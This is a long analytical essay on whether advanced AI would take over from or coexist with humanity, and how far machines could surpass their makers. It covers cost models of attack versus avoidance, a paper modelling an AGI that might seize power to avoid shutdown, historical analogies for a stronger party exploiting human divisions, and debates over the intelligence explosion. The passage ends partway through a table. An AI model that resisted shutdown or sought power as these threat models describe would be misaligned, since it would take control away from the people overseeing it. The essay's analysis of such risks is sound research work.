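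Counting only the relationships between species that exist today also creates survivorship bias, because it leaves out the worst cases, in which one species went extinct. A fair count would start with the species that were present when a more capable or better-adapted competitor arrived, and track what happened to them. The results have often been terrible on islands, where rats and brown tree snakes, introduced in small numbers, have wiped out native animals that had no defence against them.

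Counting by species also hides what happens to individuals. The Bengal cat is a favorable example of a domesticated animal. Chickens and pigs are in no danger of extinction, because people find them useful and breed them by the billion, but most of them live in close confinement until people kill them. Under Brennan-Marquez's definition, this treatment might count as subjugation, and therefore as a catastrophe. It at least suggests that being useful to a stronger party is more likely to ensure survival than a good life.

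Even if each AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the combined risk from many AIs might be too high. If a hundred AIs each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. This overstates the risk if the other AIs could stop the dangerous one, and the chances might not be independent. But a species that meets many stronger parties needs every meeting to go well, and the typical outcome of one meeting does not show that all of them will.

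This shows that the figure Brennan-Marquez uses comes from the wrong group of cases, not that catastrophe is likely. His more modest claim, that we can't infer an attack from the ability to attack, does not depend on the figure.

### Attack or avoidance

Grace supports that claim with a different argument. She would like a good romance, and taking over the universe would help if it were effortless, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that the idea is ridiculous. The same is true of almost every human goal. Takeover might be much easier for an AI, but anyone who expects it has to show that it would be easy enough to become the best available plan. She imagines superintelligent AIs that try to increase Amazon's market share within the law. In this scenario, people buy huge amounts from Amazon and often wonder whether they buy too much, but killing all humans never looks like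 the best way to raise its market share.

A simple comparison of costs shows what the answer depends on. Let F be what an AI would lose by fighting people, including any damage they did in return. Let M be the value to the AI of having people around, whether as workers or because it cares about them. Let D be the cost of putting up with people indefinitely, and R the value of the land, energy and materials that the AI could take from them. An AI that simply weighed these up would attack if

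F + M < D + R.

Brennan-Marquez is right that greater capability lowers both F and D, so comparing only those two doesn't settle whether the AI would attack. But R need not fall as the AI becomes more capable. If fighting people and avoiding them both took almost no effort, the condition would reduce to M < R, and the AI would attack whenever people were worth less to it than the things they were using. An AI that could easily get the same things from the seabed or from space would have a small R. One that cared about people, even slightly, might have a large enough M to leave them alone. Whether it attacks then depends on what it wants and what else is available to it, and hardly at all on how peacefully other species live together.

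The formula also shows a tension in the essay. Its case for avoidance relies on the weaker side being able to hit back, as gangs and desperate animals do, which makes F large only while the difference in power is fairly small. The case for indifference assumes a difference so enormous that people are no more of a nuisance than plankton. In between, people might be strong enough to threaten an AI but too weak to deter it, and neither argument would apply.

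Unlike jellyfish, people can turn a machine off, which might make them a threat to it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this possibility as a Markov decision process, in which an agent makes a series of choices, and each choice, together with chance, affects the situation it faces next. The agent is a self-interested AGI that people may shut down, and the paper examines when it would do better to seize power than to keep cooperating. The risk of shutdown adds to D in the formula. An AI could reduce that risk by defeating people, but also by moving out of their reach or giving them less reason to shut it down.

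### Conquerors, traders and mercenaries

Groups of people may be a better comparison than other species, because they make plans, bargain and deceive one another. The record between human groups is much worse for the weaker side. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire with a small expedition. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with only a few hundred Spaniards, in a country already weakened by disease and civil war. British settlers in Australia devastated Aboriginal communities and took their land, treating their institutions as if they barely existed. Subjugation has been common in human history, and it counts as catastrophe under Brennan-Marquez's definition even when most of the conquered people survive.

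Mutually beneficial trade does not always prevent conquest, and can be a step towards it. The East India Company began as a firm of merchants whose business with Indian buyers and sellers was at least partly good for both sides, but it went on to acquire an army, collect taxes and govern much of the subcontinent. Grace, by contrast, uses corporations to question the usual argument about AI risk. She notes that it applies almost word for word to them: they pursue goals of their own, can do far more than any individual and seek power. They cause plenty of problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. One answer is that corporations consist of people and so are easier to restrain. Grace accepts that this might be a good answer, but says that the argument about AI then has to include it. The East India Company also consisted of people, however, and that did not protect the Indians it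 ruled.

The closest parallels to AI may be the forces that rulers brought in themselves. According to the traditional account, Britain's leaders hired Saxon, Angle and Jute warriors to defend the coast after the Roman withdrawal, and gave them land. When the payments faltered, the warriors revolted, and over several generations their people took over most of lowland Britain. In Egypt, the Ayyubid sultans bought boys from the steppe and trained them as elite cavalry loyal only to their masters. These soldiers, the Mamluks, eventually overthrew the dynasty and ruled in its place.

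A list of conquests is also a biased sample, because mercenaries who left when their contracts ended are less likely to be remembered than those who seized power. Like the count of species, it shows what can happen, but not how often. The conquerors also had human motives, such as gold, land and status, which an AI might not share.

The details of these cases do not fit the two-sided framing well either. Cortés won largely because peoples who resented Aztec rule fought on his side. The Manchus took Beijing in 1644 after a Ming general, Wu Sangui, let them through the Great Wall to fight a rebel army. In both cases the invaders joined an existing conflict, and some local people expected to benefit. So the complaint that humanity is not a single party is probably correct, but not very reassuring. Divisions among people could make a shared outcome possible, and they could also be the easiest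 way for an AI to gain power.

### The case for only two options

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defends the narrow choice most directly. In *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), he compares four kinds of control using the example of a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as its passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that exercise would do them good.

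Yampolskiy concludes that people can have safety or control but not both in full: "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." For example, as a self-driving car gets better at looking after its passenger, the passenger has less say in where it goes. People who keep control can give foolish, contradictory or malicious orders. If an AI makes the decisions instead, people may be safe, but they are no longer in charge. He compares them to babies, who are better off with much more capable adults looking after them but do not run the household.

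His argument against perfect explicit control is a paradox. An AI ordered to disobey fails to follow the order whether it obeys or not. This is valid but rules out very little, because no employee could follow that order either, and employers still have a good deal of control over their staff. His argument against a well-meaning AI adviser is that its values would have to differ from ours for it to be useful. That does not follow, because a doctor can want exactly what the patient wants and still be useful because of what the doctor knows.

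Yampolskiy also concedes more than his slogan suggests. He calls aligned and implicit control intermediate cases that trade some safety for some control. He accepts that people could find a balance by giving up some capability, and that such a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. This is a mixed outcome, which the framing leaves out. But he argues that there is no such thing as partial safety when human survival is at stake. The disagreement is therefore about whether imperfect control would be good enough, which a proof that perfect control is impossible cannot settle.

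A better argument for his position concerns who has the final say. If people decide some matters and machines decide others, somebody has to settle disputes about who decides what, and whoever can change that division seems to hold the real power. Constitutional governments avoid this problem by dividing the final say among courts, parliaments and voters, each of which can obstruct the others. But this works because none is overwhelmingly stronger than the rest. If machines were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, any division of powers would last only as long as the machines chose to respect it, unless some of them were willing and able to enforce it against the others.

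Competition between AIs might not protect people. In *Stages of Survival*, the blogger thezvi considers futures in which people have lost control and AGIs compete with one another. He thinks the chances of avoiding catastrophe look bleak unless the AGIs are committed to human survival strongly enough to resist the pressure to abandon it in order to win. He leaves open whether losing control would itself be a catastrophe. Someone who thinks it would be has little reason to distinguish between a kind machine ruler and a cruel one, and will find framing the choice as human or machine control more natural than someone who mainly cares how people live.

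Some people accept that control can be shared but still think there are few possibilities. They argue that if people and AIs coexist and interact, either people have full control, AIs do, or they share it, and only a few of these arrangements could be stable. One reply is that sharing covers nearly everything in dispute, from an AI with a veto over one technology to people with a veto over one AI. Another is that no arrangement has to be stable. Neither "humans" nor "AI" is a fixed group, so control could keep moving between factions that each include people and AIs.

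A world like that would last only while no faction could make its lead permanent. The Ottoman Empire was in a similar position in its last decades. It was weak and deep in debt, and it survived largely because the European powers preferred a feeble Ottoman state to letting a rival take Constantinople. The arrangement held through several crises, until the powers went to war in 1914 and the empire joined the losing side.

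## Can a machine be more capable than the people who made it?

If machines could not surpass their makers, people would never have to share control with a stronger party. Machines already surpass their makers at some tasks. A crane lifts more than its engineers can, and a pocket calculator multiplies faster than anyone who worked on it. These examples refute, if taken literally, the view of some writers that no machine can surpass its makers because everything in it comes from them. The more interesting claim is that a machine cannot surpass its makers in intelligence, because it cannot have ideas, understanding or purposes that they did not put there.

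### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace made the best-known version of this claim in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She was partly trying to dampen excitement, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article about the language people use for AI, quotes her warning against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. It also quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1887 that reasoning machines had no originality or initiative and could not find their own problems.

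In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replied to Lovelace that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought her objection wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but learning them does not make anyone a grandmaster. Likewise, a programmer can write every instruction in a program without knowing what the program will do. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, Turing also suggested that people could order a computer to be original by programming it to give answers they could not predict.

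To surpass its makers, a machine has to give answers that are good as well as unexpected, because even a pair of dice can produce unexpected results. It therefore needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones that does not depend on its makers' judgment.

In his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine could outplay its designer if it combined random variation with selection. The designer does not need to know any good strategies. The machine can try out different ways of playing and keep the ones that win, much as natural selection keeps the variations that help an animal survive.

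The results of its games can give a machine skill that its designer lacks. If draws are impossible, each result provides at most one bit of information, which is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. A thousand games can provide up to a thousand bits, in principle enough to pick out one strategy from 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A machine that varied its play blindly would learn much less per game, but what it learned would still come from the games and not from the designer. Lovelace would still be right that the machine was following orders, but those orders would describe how to look for a strategy without containing the one it found.

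### Wiener and Samuel

By the end of the 1950s, a checkers (draughts) program that learned from its own games was beating Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote it. Samuel had started work on the program in 1949. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it was one of the first successful programs that could teach themselves. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies but could not search to the end of the game. It therefore had to estimate how good each position was, by giving numerical weights to features such as the number of pieces each side had and how freely they could move. It adjusted these weights based on its results and remembered positions it had already analysed.

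Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used game-playing programs that learn as his main example in a December 1959 lecture. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the version published in *Science* the following May, Wiener (1960) argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play, learning programs were markedly better at checkers than the person who had programmed them, and that people who had played against them said they showed originality. He added that the programs were still clumsy in the endgame, and that the brain would remain better at some level for a long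 time.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are, in his view, the programmer's own or derived from them by rules the programmer chose. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the words "Wiener to the contrary", missing from the other version, which make it clear that Samuel was answering Wiener.

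Samuel accepted that machines, including his own program, could surpass their makers in performance. Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that the program was by then beating Samuel consistently. Samuel explained that the computer's memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. It used no information or techniques that people could not know. He expected the same to be true of a champion chess program, and even thought that programs would one day instruct a machine to design and build a more powerful one, once people had shown it how.

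Wiener's main examples did not require a machine to have a will of its own either. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, he wrote, it may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. In both cases the machine does exactly what people told it to do, but they asked for the wrong thing and could not correct it in time. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, but he described it as essentially a danger of intellectual laziness.

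They therefore agreed about performance, and largely agreed that a machine's purposes come from people. They disagreed about whether this keeps people in control. Wiener thought it did not, because a fast machine might do serious damage before anyone understood what it was doing. He also compared machines to clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters, because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". This comparison goes further than his other examples because a slave has wishes of his own.

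Samuel thought that people would remain superior to machines because teaching a machine to be intelligent takes "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than the machine has. He allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. But he put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain's connections at about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. He said that progress would come only as people understood thinking better, and that their ability to control the machine would grow with that understanding.

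Most recent progress in AI has not happened that way. Engineers understand the procedure that trains a neural network, but they often can't explain how the finished network reaches its answers. Samuel's program was an early, mild example. Wiener pointed out in *God and Golem, Inc.* that Samuel was no checkers expert. He understood how to make a program learn the game, but not necessarily everything it learned.

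In the same book, Wiener seems to answer Samuel. He grants that in one sense the designer built all of the machine's intelligence into it, but argues that the designer cannot have foreseen all its new habits, or he would have beaten it easily. This doesn't quite follow, because someone can know exactly how a calculator works and still lose a multiplication race against it. The program's victories were also modest evidence. Wiener admits that Samuel could beat it again after a little more instruction and practice, and *Learning to Play* rates it as only amateur level around the 1970s. Later programs provided much better evidence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which nobody on the team that built it could have done.

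Wiener was less worried in 1952, when he wrote in a paper that the machine's dangers were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) praised that paper in comments written long after Wiener's death and called Wiener's later fears almost paranoid. Samuel explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he believed that computers would always be far simpler than brains. Samuel then listed ways in which computers had been catching up. This removed much of the reason for Wiener's 1952 conclusion, but Samuel said that the conclusion was still valid.

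### A proof that the designer stays ahead

Samuel offered no proof that a maker must understand more than the machine does. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, proves a similar claim for an idealised case. He measures intelligence with ordinals, which are numbers that continue past infinity.

An ordinal marks a position in an ordered list. The first position after all the whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) is ω (omega). It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω² and ω^ω. Counting down through the ordinals always ends after a finite number of steps, even though counting up can go on forever. Any step down from ω, for example, lands on a whole number, perhaps a very large one, and only a finite number of steps remain from there.

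Under Alexander's rule, a computer program names the smallest ordinal bigger than every ordinal named by the programs it prints. A program that prints nothing names 0. A program that prints only the program for 0 names 1, and a program that prints only the program for 1 names 2. A program that runs forever, printing a program for each finite number in turn, names ω. A program is a valid name only if everything it prints is also a valid name, and the ordinals that can be named this way are called computable.

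Naming larger ordinals takes some creativity, because the agent has to notice a pattern and find a way to jump past all of it at once. Alexander conjectures that each such jump requires more intelligence than the ones before it. He therefore defines an agent's level of intelligence as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal the agent knows a valid name for.

Unlike people, these agents know every logical consequence of what they know, are never wrong, and have forever to list truths in what Alexander compares to an empty room. They are "mechanical" in the sense that a computer program could produce the list.

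Suppose agent A knows that agent B is never wrong, and also knows B's code, meaning a program that lists what B knows. The proof has four steps.

1. A uses B's code to write a new program, P, which prints every program that B knows to be a valid name.
2. Since A knows that B is never wrong, A knows that everything P prints is a valid name.
3. A also knows the rule that a program is a valid name if it prints only valid names. So A knows that P is a valid name.
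4. P names the smallest ordinal bigger than all the ones B can name. A can therefore name an ordinal that is too large for B, and has a higher level of intelligence.

For example, if B could name every whole number but nothing larger, B's level would be ω. P would then be a name for ω, so A's level would be at least ω + 1.

Alexander applies this to AI by reasoning that a designer presumably knows the code of the machine it designs, and that a designer who wanted the machine to be intelligent would make sure it did not believe mathematical falsehoods. If so, the designer is A, the machine is B, and the machine counts as less intelligent than its designer.

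A second result does not depend on accepting ordinals as a measure of intelligence. There can be no endless chain of agents in which each knows the code of the next one and knows that the next one is never wrong, because their levels would have to go down forever. Alexander considers this evidence against an intelligence explosion, but he says only that an explosion is not a foregone conclusion and does not claim to have ruled one out.

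### Do real designers fit the proof?

The proof is valid, so its relevance depends on whether its assumptions hold for real machines. It requires little understanding of how trained systems work, though the lack of a full understanding is the most obvious reason to doubt that the assumptions hold. A company that has a model's complete code, including the numbers learned in training, can run it and collect its answers without knowing how it reaches them, which is roughly all that step 1 requires.

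For trained systems, the proof fails at step 2 instead. Developers do not know that a language model is never wrong about mathematics, and they usually know that it sometimes is. Even being 99 per cent sure that a machine made no mistakes would not be enough, because the proof requires the designer to know this. A machine could therefore surpass its designer by relying on a mathematical principle that was true but that the designer only suspected was true. It might then name ordinals that the designer could not, and the designer would be unable to vouch for them.

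Alexander describes another exception. Two designers could each write half of a machine's code and keep it secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so neither could write P, and the machine might be more intelligent than both of them. He compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law, a principle in biology that rules out an infinite chain of organisms in which each produces the next asexually. This exception is narrower than it looks, because anyone with access to a whole program can run it without having read all of it. Large teams build most software, and often no member has read all the code. If the two designers combined their halves, they could write P together.

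A machine can also keep learning after it leaves its designer. Alexander replies that the designer would be ahead again if told everything the machine has observed since then. But that compares the machine with a better-informed designer than the one who built it. Samuel's program surpassed him by learning from games, and someone who lost to such a program would take little comfort in knowing that he might have won if he had been able to absorb the same experience.

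The proof also does not depend on who made the machine. A stranger who downloaded B's code and somehow knew that B was never wrong would also outrank it. A is ahead because it can rely on everything B knows and then add one more step. Someone who copies an encyclopedia and adds a correct entry has a better encyclopedia, but that does not show that he could have written the original.

The biggest problem is that the measure ignores speed. The agents have unlimited time, so two copies of the same program have the same level even if one runs a million times faster. Samuel thought his program's advantage came from its speed. If a machine proves theorems from a fixed set of axioms, a mathematician who knows that those axioms are sound can in principle name a larger ordinal than the machine can. Yet the machine might prove more useful theorems in an afternoon than the mathematician could in a lifetime,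 and the ordinal would hardly matter if the two were competing to design a better engine or win a war.

Alexander compares his measure to IQ and accepts that no single number captures intelligence. His second result avoids this problem, but it rules out only an infinite chain, not one of a billion generations.

### Methods that can be improved

Chalmers came to the opposite conclusion by asking how people are likely to build intelligent machines, instead of what they must know about them. He argues partly from evolution, which produced human intelligence without intelligence or foresight. People have foresight, so in principle they should be able to produce human-level intelligence too, and much faster.

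Evolution produced Lovelace without understanding anything, which is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a maker must always understand more than the thing it makes. It is weaker evidence about how hard it will be for people to build a machine more capable than themselves. Evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, and people cannot run an experiment on that scale. There is also a selection effect, which Carl Shulman and Bostrom have discussed. Only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to ask the question, so people would find that evolution had produced intelligence here even if it fails to do so on almost every planet where life begins.

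The argument from evolution supports only the claim that machines can match people. To argue that they can exceed people, Chalmers relies on what can be called the extension premise. He calls a method of building AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If people reach human-level AI by an extendible method, they will be able to improve the method and go beyond the human level. This follows from the definition, so the argument depends on whether the first human-level AI will come from an extendible method.

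Not every method is extendible. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers points out, better sex would not produce more intelligent babies. Uploading a person's mind might have the same limitation, since a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. The copy might run faster, though, and a fast enough copy could get more done than the original. Chalmers thinks that ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and nothing about a learning method suggests that it would stop working at exactly the human level.

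One objection is that a method might improve easily up to the human level and then stall, for instance because the machine learns by imitating people and has no better examples to learn from. Stalling at that level would be a coincidence for most methods, but perhaps not for one that depends on human examples. Chess and Go programs have passed the best human players without stalling, so the objection doesn't hold in general. It is stronger in subjects where nobody can easily check whether an answer is better than a human one.

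The premise also leaves open how far an improved method could go. That depends partly on whether gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

### Learning without human limits

In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, Yang (2026) tries to remove three limits that, in Yang's view, human creators still place on the capabilities of language models. First, a trained model needs a great deal of data to learn anything new, which makes it hard to learn from a small collection of specialised texts. Second, its original training relies on a finite supply of human writing. Third, its training methods are restricted to algorithms that human researchers can discover and try out.

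Learning from human writing does not necessarily limit a machine to the level of the people who wrote it. Suppose that 101 doctors each choose correctly between two possible diagnoses 60 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A machine that learned to give the majority's diagnosis would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Real doctors often make the same mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller. Still, a machine that combines what many people know can do better than any one of them. The supply of human writing limits how much a machine can learn this way, but that limit may be well above the level of any individual.

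Yang's first experiment deals with small collections of text. People can learn a good deal from reading a specialised book once, but a language model usually has to see the same fact expressed in many ways. Yang's method, EntiGraph, expands a small collection into a larger, more varied one for training. The experiments test whether the model can answer questions about the original texts. The method makes better use of what people have written, but the facts still come from that writing.

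The second experiment concerns the shortage of human data. Given a fixed amount of it, a model generates additional text and trains on both. Yang finds that this improves the basic abilities the model gains from its initial training. The comparison holds computing power equal, so extra computation alone would not explain the improvement. The model also gets no help from an existing model trained to follow instructions, whose greater capability might otherwise have explained the gain. The result is surprising because the new text contains no new observations of the world. One explanation is that ordinary training leaves much of the information in human writing unused, and that rewriting the text makes more of that information available. If so, the method should eventually run out of information to extract.

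The third experiment is closest to Ashby's question. Yang has AI systems propose ideas for training language models, and an automated system implements and tests them. Yang concludes that AI can search a larger range of learning algorithms this way than researchers could explore by hand. The advantage comes from quantity, so the AI's ideas can typically be worse than a researcher's, because a system that tests thousands of ideas needs only a few to work. If each idea had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a real improvement, a researcher who tried 20 would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding one, and a system that tried 5,000 would have a more than 99 per cent chance.

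As with Ashby's chess player, this works only if there is a reliable test. Running a training method and measuring the result is a fairly good test, though it can be slow and expensive. Samuel's point about purposes still applies as long as people choose what to measure, even when the AI finds an algorithm that no person would have thought of. But Wiener's point about the bottle factory also applies, because a search finds whatever scores best on the test, whether or not that is what people wanted.

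## How far beyond human ability can machines go?

Chalmers's extension premise is that people can improve on whatever method first produces human-level AI. That would make machines only a little more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Good argued in 1965 that machines could go further through an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI that is better than people at designing machines could build a better AI, which could build a better one still. Most researchers now call this recursive self-improvement.

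### The proportionality thesis

Good's reasoning shows at most that each machine would be better than the one before, not how much better, and a long run of tiny improvements might never add up to a large one. Chalmers tries to close this gap with his amplification premise, which is that once a machine is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, superintelligence will follow within decades, unless something stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. The argument for this premise has four steps.

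1. Call the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator AI₁, and the creator AI₀. Let δ (delta) be the ratio of their intelligence.
2. A system that is δ times as intelligent as its creator can design systems δ times as intelligent as any its creator could design. AI₁ can therefore build AI₂, which is δ times as intelligent as AI₁.
3. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to every machine after it.
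4. Enough increases of this size add up to superintelligence.

If each machine were 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations would produce a hundredfold increase.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, the proportionality thesis. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations of one kind of machine that people can build.

The argument also needs a sensible scale for intelligence, because the same growth could look explosive on one scale and gradual on another. Steady multiplication, for example, looks like steady addition on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers therefore offers a second version that does not use the concept of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. If each program can write another that is better at programming, programming ability will explode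 and the linked abilities will grow with it. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and he leaves open whether it holds for waging war or solving social problems.

### Gains that shrink

The thesis could fail because of diminishing returns. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains compound as follows:

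1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

However many generations followed, the last machine would be only about 21 per cent more intelligent than the system that started the series.

Halving is a rapid decline, though. If each gain were nine-tenths of the one before (10 per cent, 9 per cent, 8.1 per cent and so on), the limit would be about 2.65 times the starting level. If the gains were 10 per cent, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, there would be no limit, but doubling the starting level would take more than 600 generations. How far machines can improve therefore depends on how fast the gains shrink, not only on whether they shrink or go on for ever. Nobody knows that rate for machines that design machines.

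The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the argument is unsound, because gains that shrink exponentially reach a limit. Chalmers replied that the argument stipulates a minimum size for each gain, so a critic has to attack the proportionality thesis itself. He is right about the logic, but he concedes that his case may depend largely on the thesis, and his evidence for it is thin. He suggests that a 10 per cent increase would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next increase larger. He also says that a relatively small difference in design ability among people, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important.

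Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example samples a single moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He also objects that the example equates intelligence with skill at designing machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. The example does not support the version of the argument without intelligence either, because it is doubtful that Turing's machines could design anything, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person may have been enormous.

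A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. If people trained a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher, that superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, probably because every pupil's brain has a roughly fixed capacity. Machines might not have this limit, because their designers can give them more memory and faster processors. But an intelligence explosion would then depend partly on hardware, and cleverer designs alone may not be enough.

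Chalmers has a fallback argument that does not depend on the thesis. Suppose machines never became much cleverer than the best people but became far faster and more numerous. A system that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years would be far more capable than any human group, whether or not anyone called it more intelligent.

### Doubts about runaway growth

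Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected machines to become superhuman within 30 or 40 years, but argued that their intelligence would not grow exponentially. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence and questions only whether the predicted growth would follow. Neither disputes that machines could surpass people, only how far and how quickly they would do so.

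Walsh doubts that speed is enough. Adapting an idea from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, he says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks faster chips alone will produce intelligence, but it is weaker against Chalmers's fallback, which starts from machines that can already do the work.

One of the arguments he considers strongest is that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. By 2016, neural networks had made great progress at recognising speech, but this had not improved their learning algorithms, which people still had to refine by hand. The distinction is sound, but whether machines lack the second ability is a question of fact, and the evidence has changed a great deal since 2016.

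Thorstad's main objection is that fast growth rarely lasts. In 1960, a well-known model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026. Population grew very fast for much of the twentieth century, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to show that rapid growth will continue through several orders of magnitude, and Thorstad thinks a claim this unusual needs especially strong evidence.

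He also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a trend called Moore's law, but only because research effort grew eighteenfold. The best transistors are now only about ten atoms across, so physics is also starting to limit how much smaller they can get.

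In response to the eighteenfold figure, Genewein and colleagues argue that training more human researchers takes years and a great deal of money, but a company with AI researchers could run twenty times as many copies within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. This is a strong reply where thinking is the bottleneck in research. Eighteenfold growth over 43 years is only about 7 per cent a year, and the supply of digital researchers could grow far faster than that. But a larger workforce would also use up the easy ideas sooner, and it would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

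That waiting is what Thorstad calls a bottleneck. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth does not change, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Runaway growth therefore requires every slow step to speed up.

His last argument is that enormous increases in computing power have brought only modest increases in ability. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power produced linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and other tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, at least for games, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 to about a hundred to one. A straight line on that scale means that the odds are growing exponentially, so the choice of scale is a problem for sceptics as well as believers.

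Thorstad's case is strongest against the most extreme forecasts. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the rate at which intelligence grows equals design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence while difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, and in one version of his model intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He bases this assumption on Moore's law, supposing that roughly constant effort had produced it. But the effort had grown eighteenfold, which suggests that improvement became harder.

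### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues think that AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, mainly because of differences between computers and brains. They list six advantages of digital minds:

- They can take in and produce information very quickly. Existing language models can read several books in seconds.
- More computing power lets them think faster, or explore more lines of thought at once.
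- They can have a far larger working memory, and can memorise much of the internet.
- They can move from one computer to a better one.
- People can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause and restart the copies.
- Copies can share what they learn directly, without having to explain it in words.

People also benefit from faster computers, but they cannot copy an experienced surgeon overnight. The gap between machines and people should therefore widen as computing power grows. In recent years, companies have each year been able to buy about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar and have spent about 2.5 times as much on it, while better algorithms have cut the amount needed for the same result to about a third. Together these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would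 be a ten-billionfold increase. This assumes that researchers keep finding better algorithms and investors keep spending more, which is partly what is in dispute.

Even on a much slower trend, in which the cost of running an AI falls fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest companies can pay for now, even if the best AI never improved.

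Computers have disadvantages too. Brains may be more energy-efficient. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep, abstract ideas partly because they can communicate only a little at a time and so have to compress what they know. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of data might never need to compress what it knows.

### Seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues also list seven things that could slow or stop progress after AGI, and what might counter each of them.

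| Bottleneck | Why it might slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good human text to train on | Data from simulations, from practice and from AI itself; methods that need less data |
| Cost and resources | Money, chips and energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Income from AI; more efficient systems; new infrastructure |
| Neural networks | The present approach cannot reach AGI | Additions to it, or a new approach, perhaps found with AI's help |
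| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Many cheap AI researchers; better choice of experiments |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human ideas cannot form fundamentally new ones | Large groups of AIs; learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably measure general ability above the human level | AI that writes tests and helps people give feedback |
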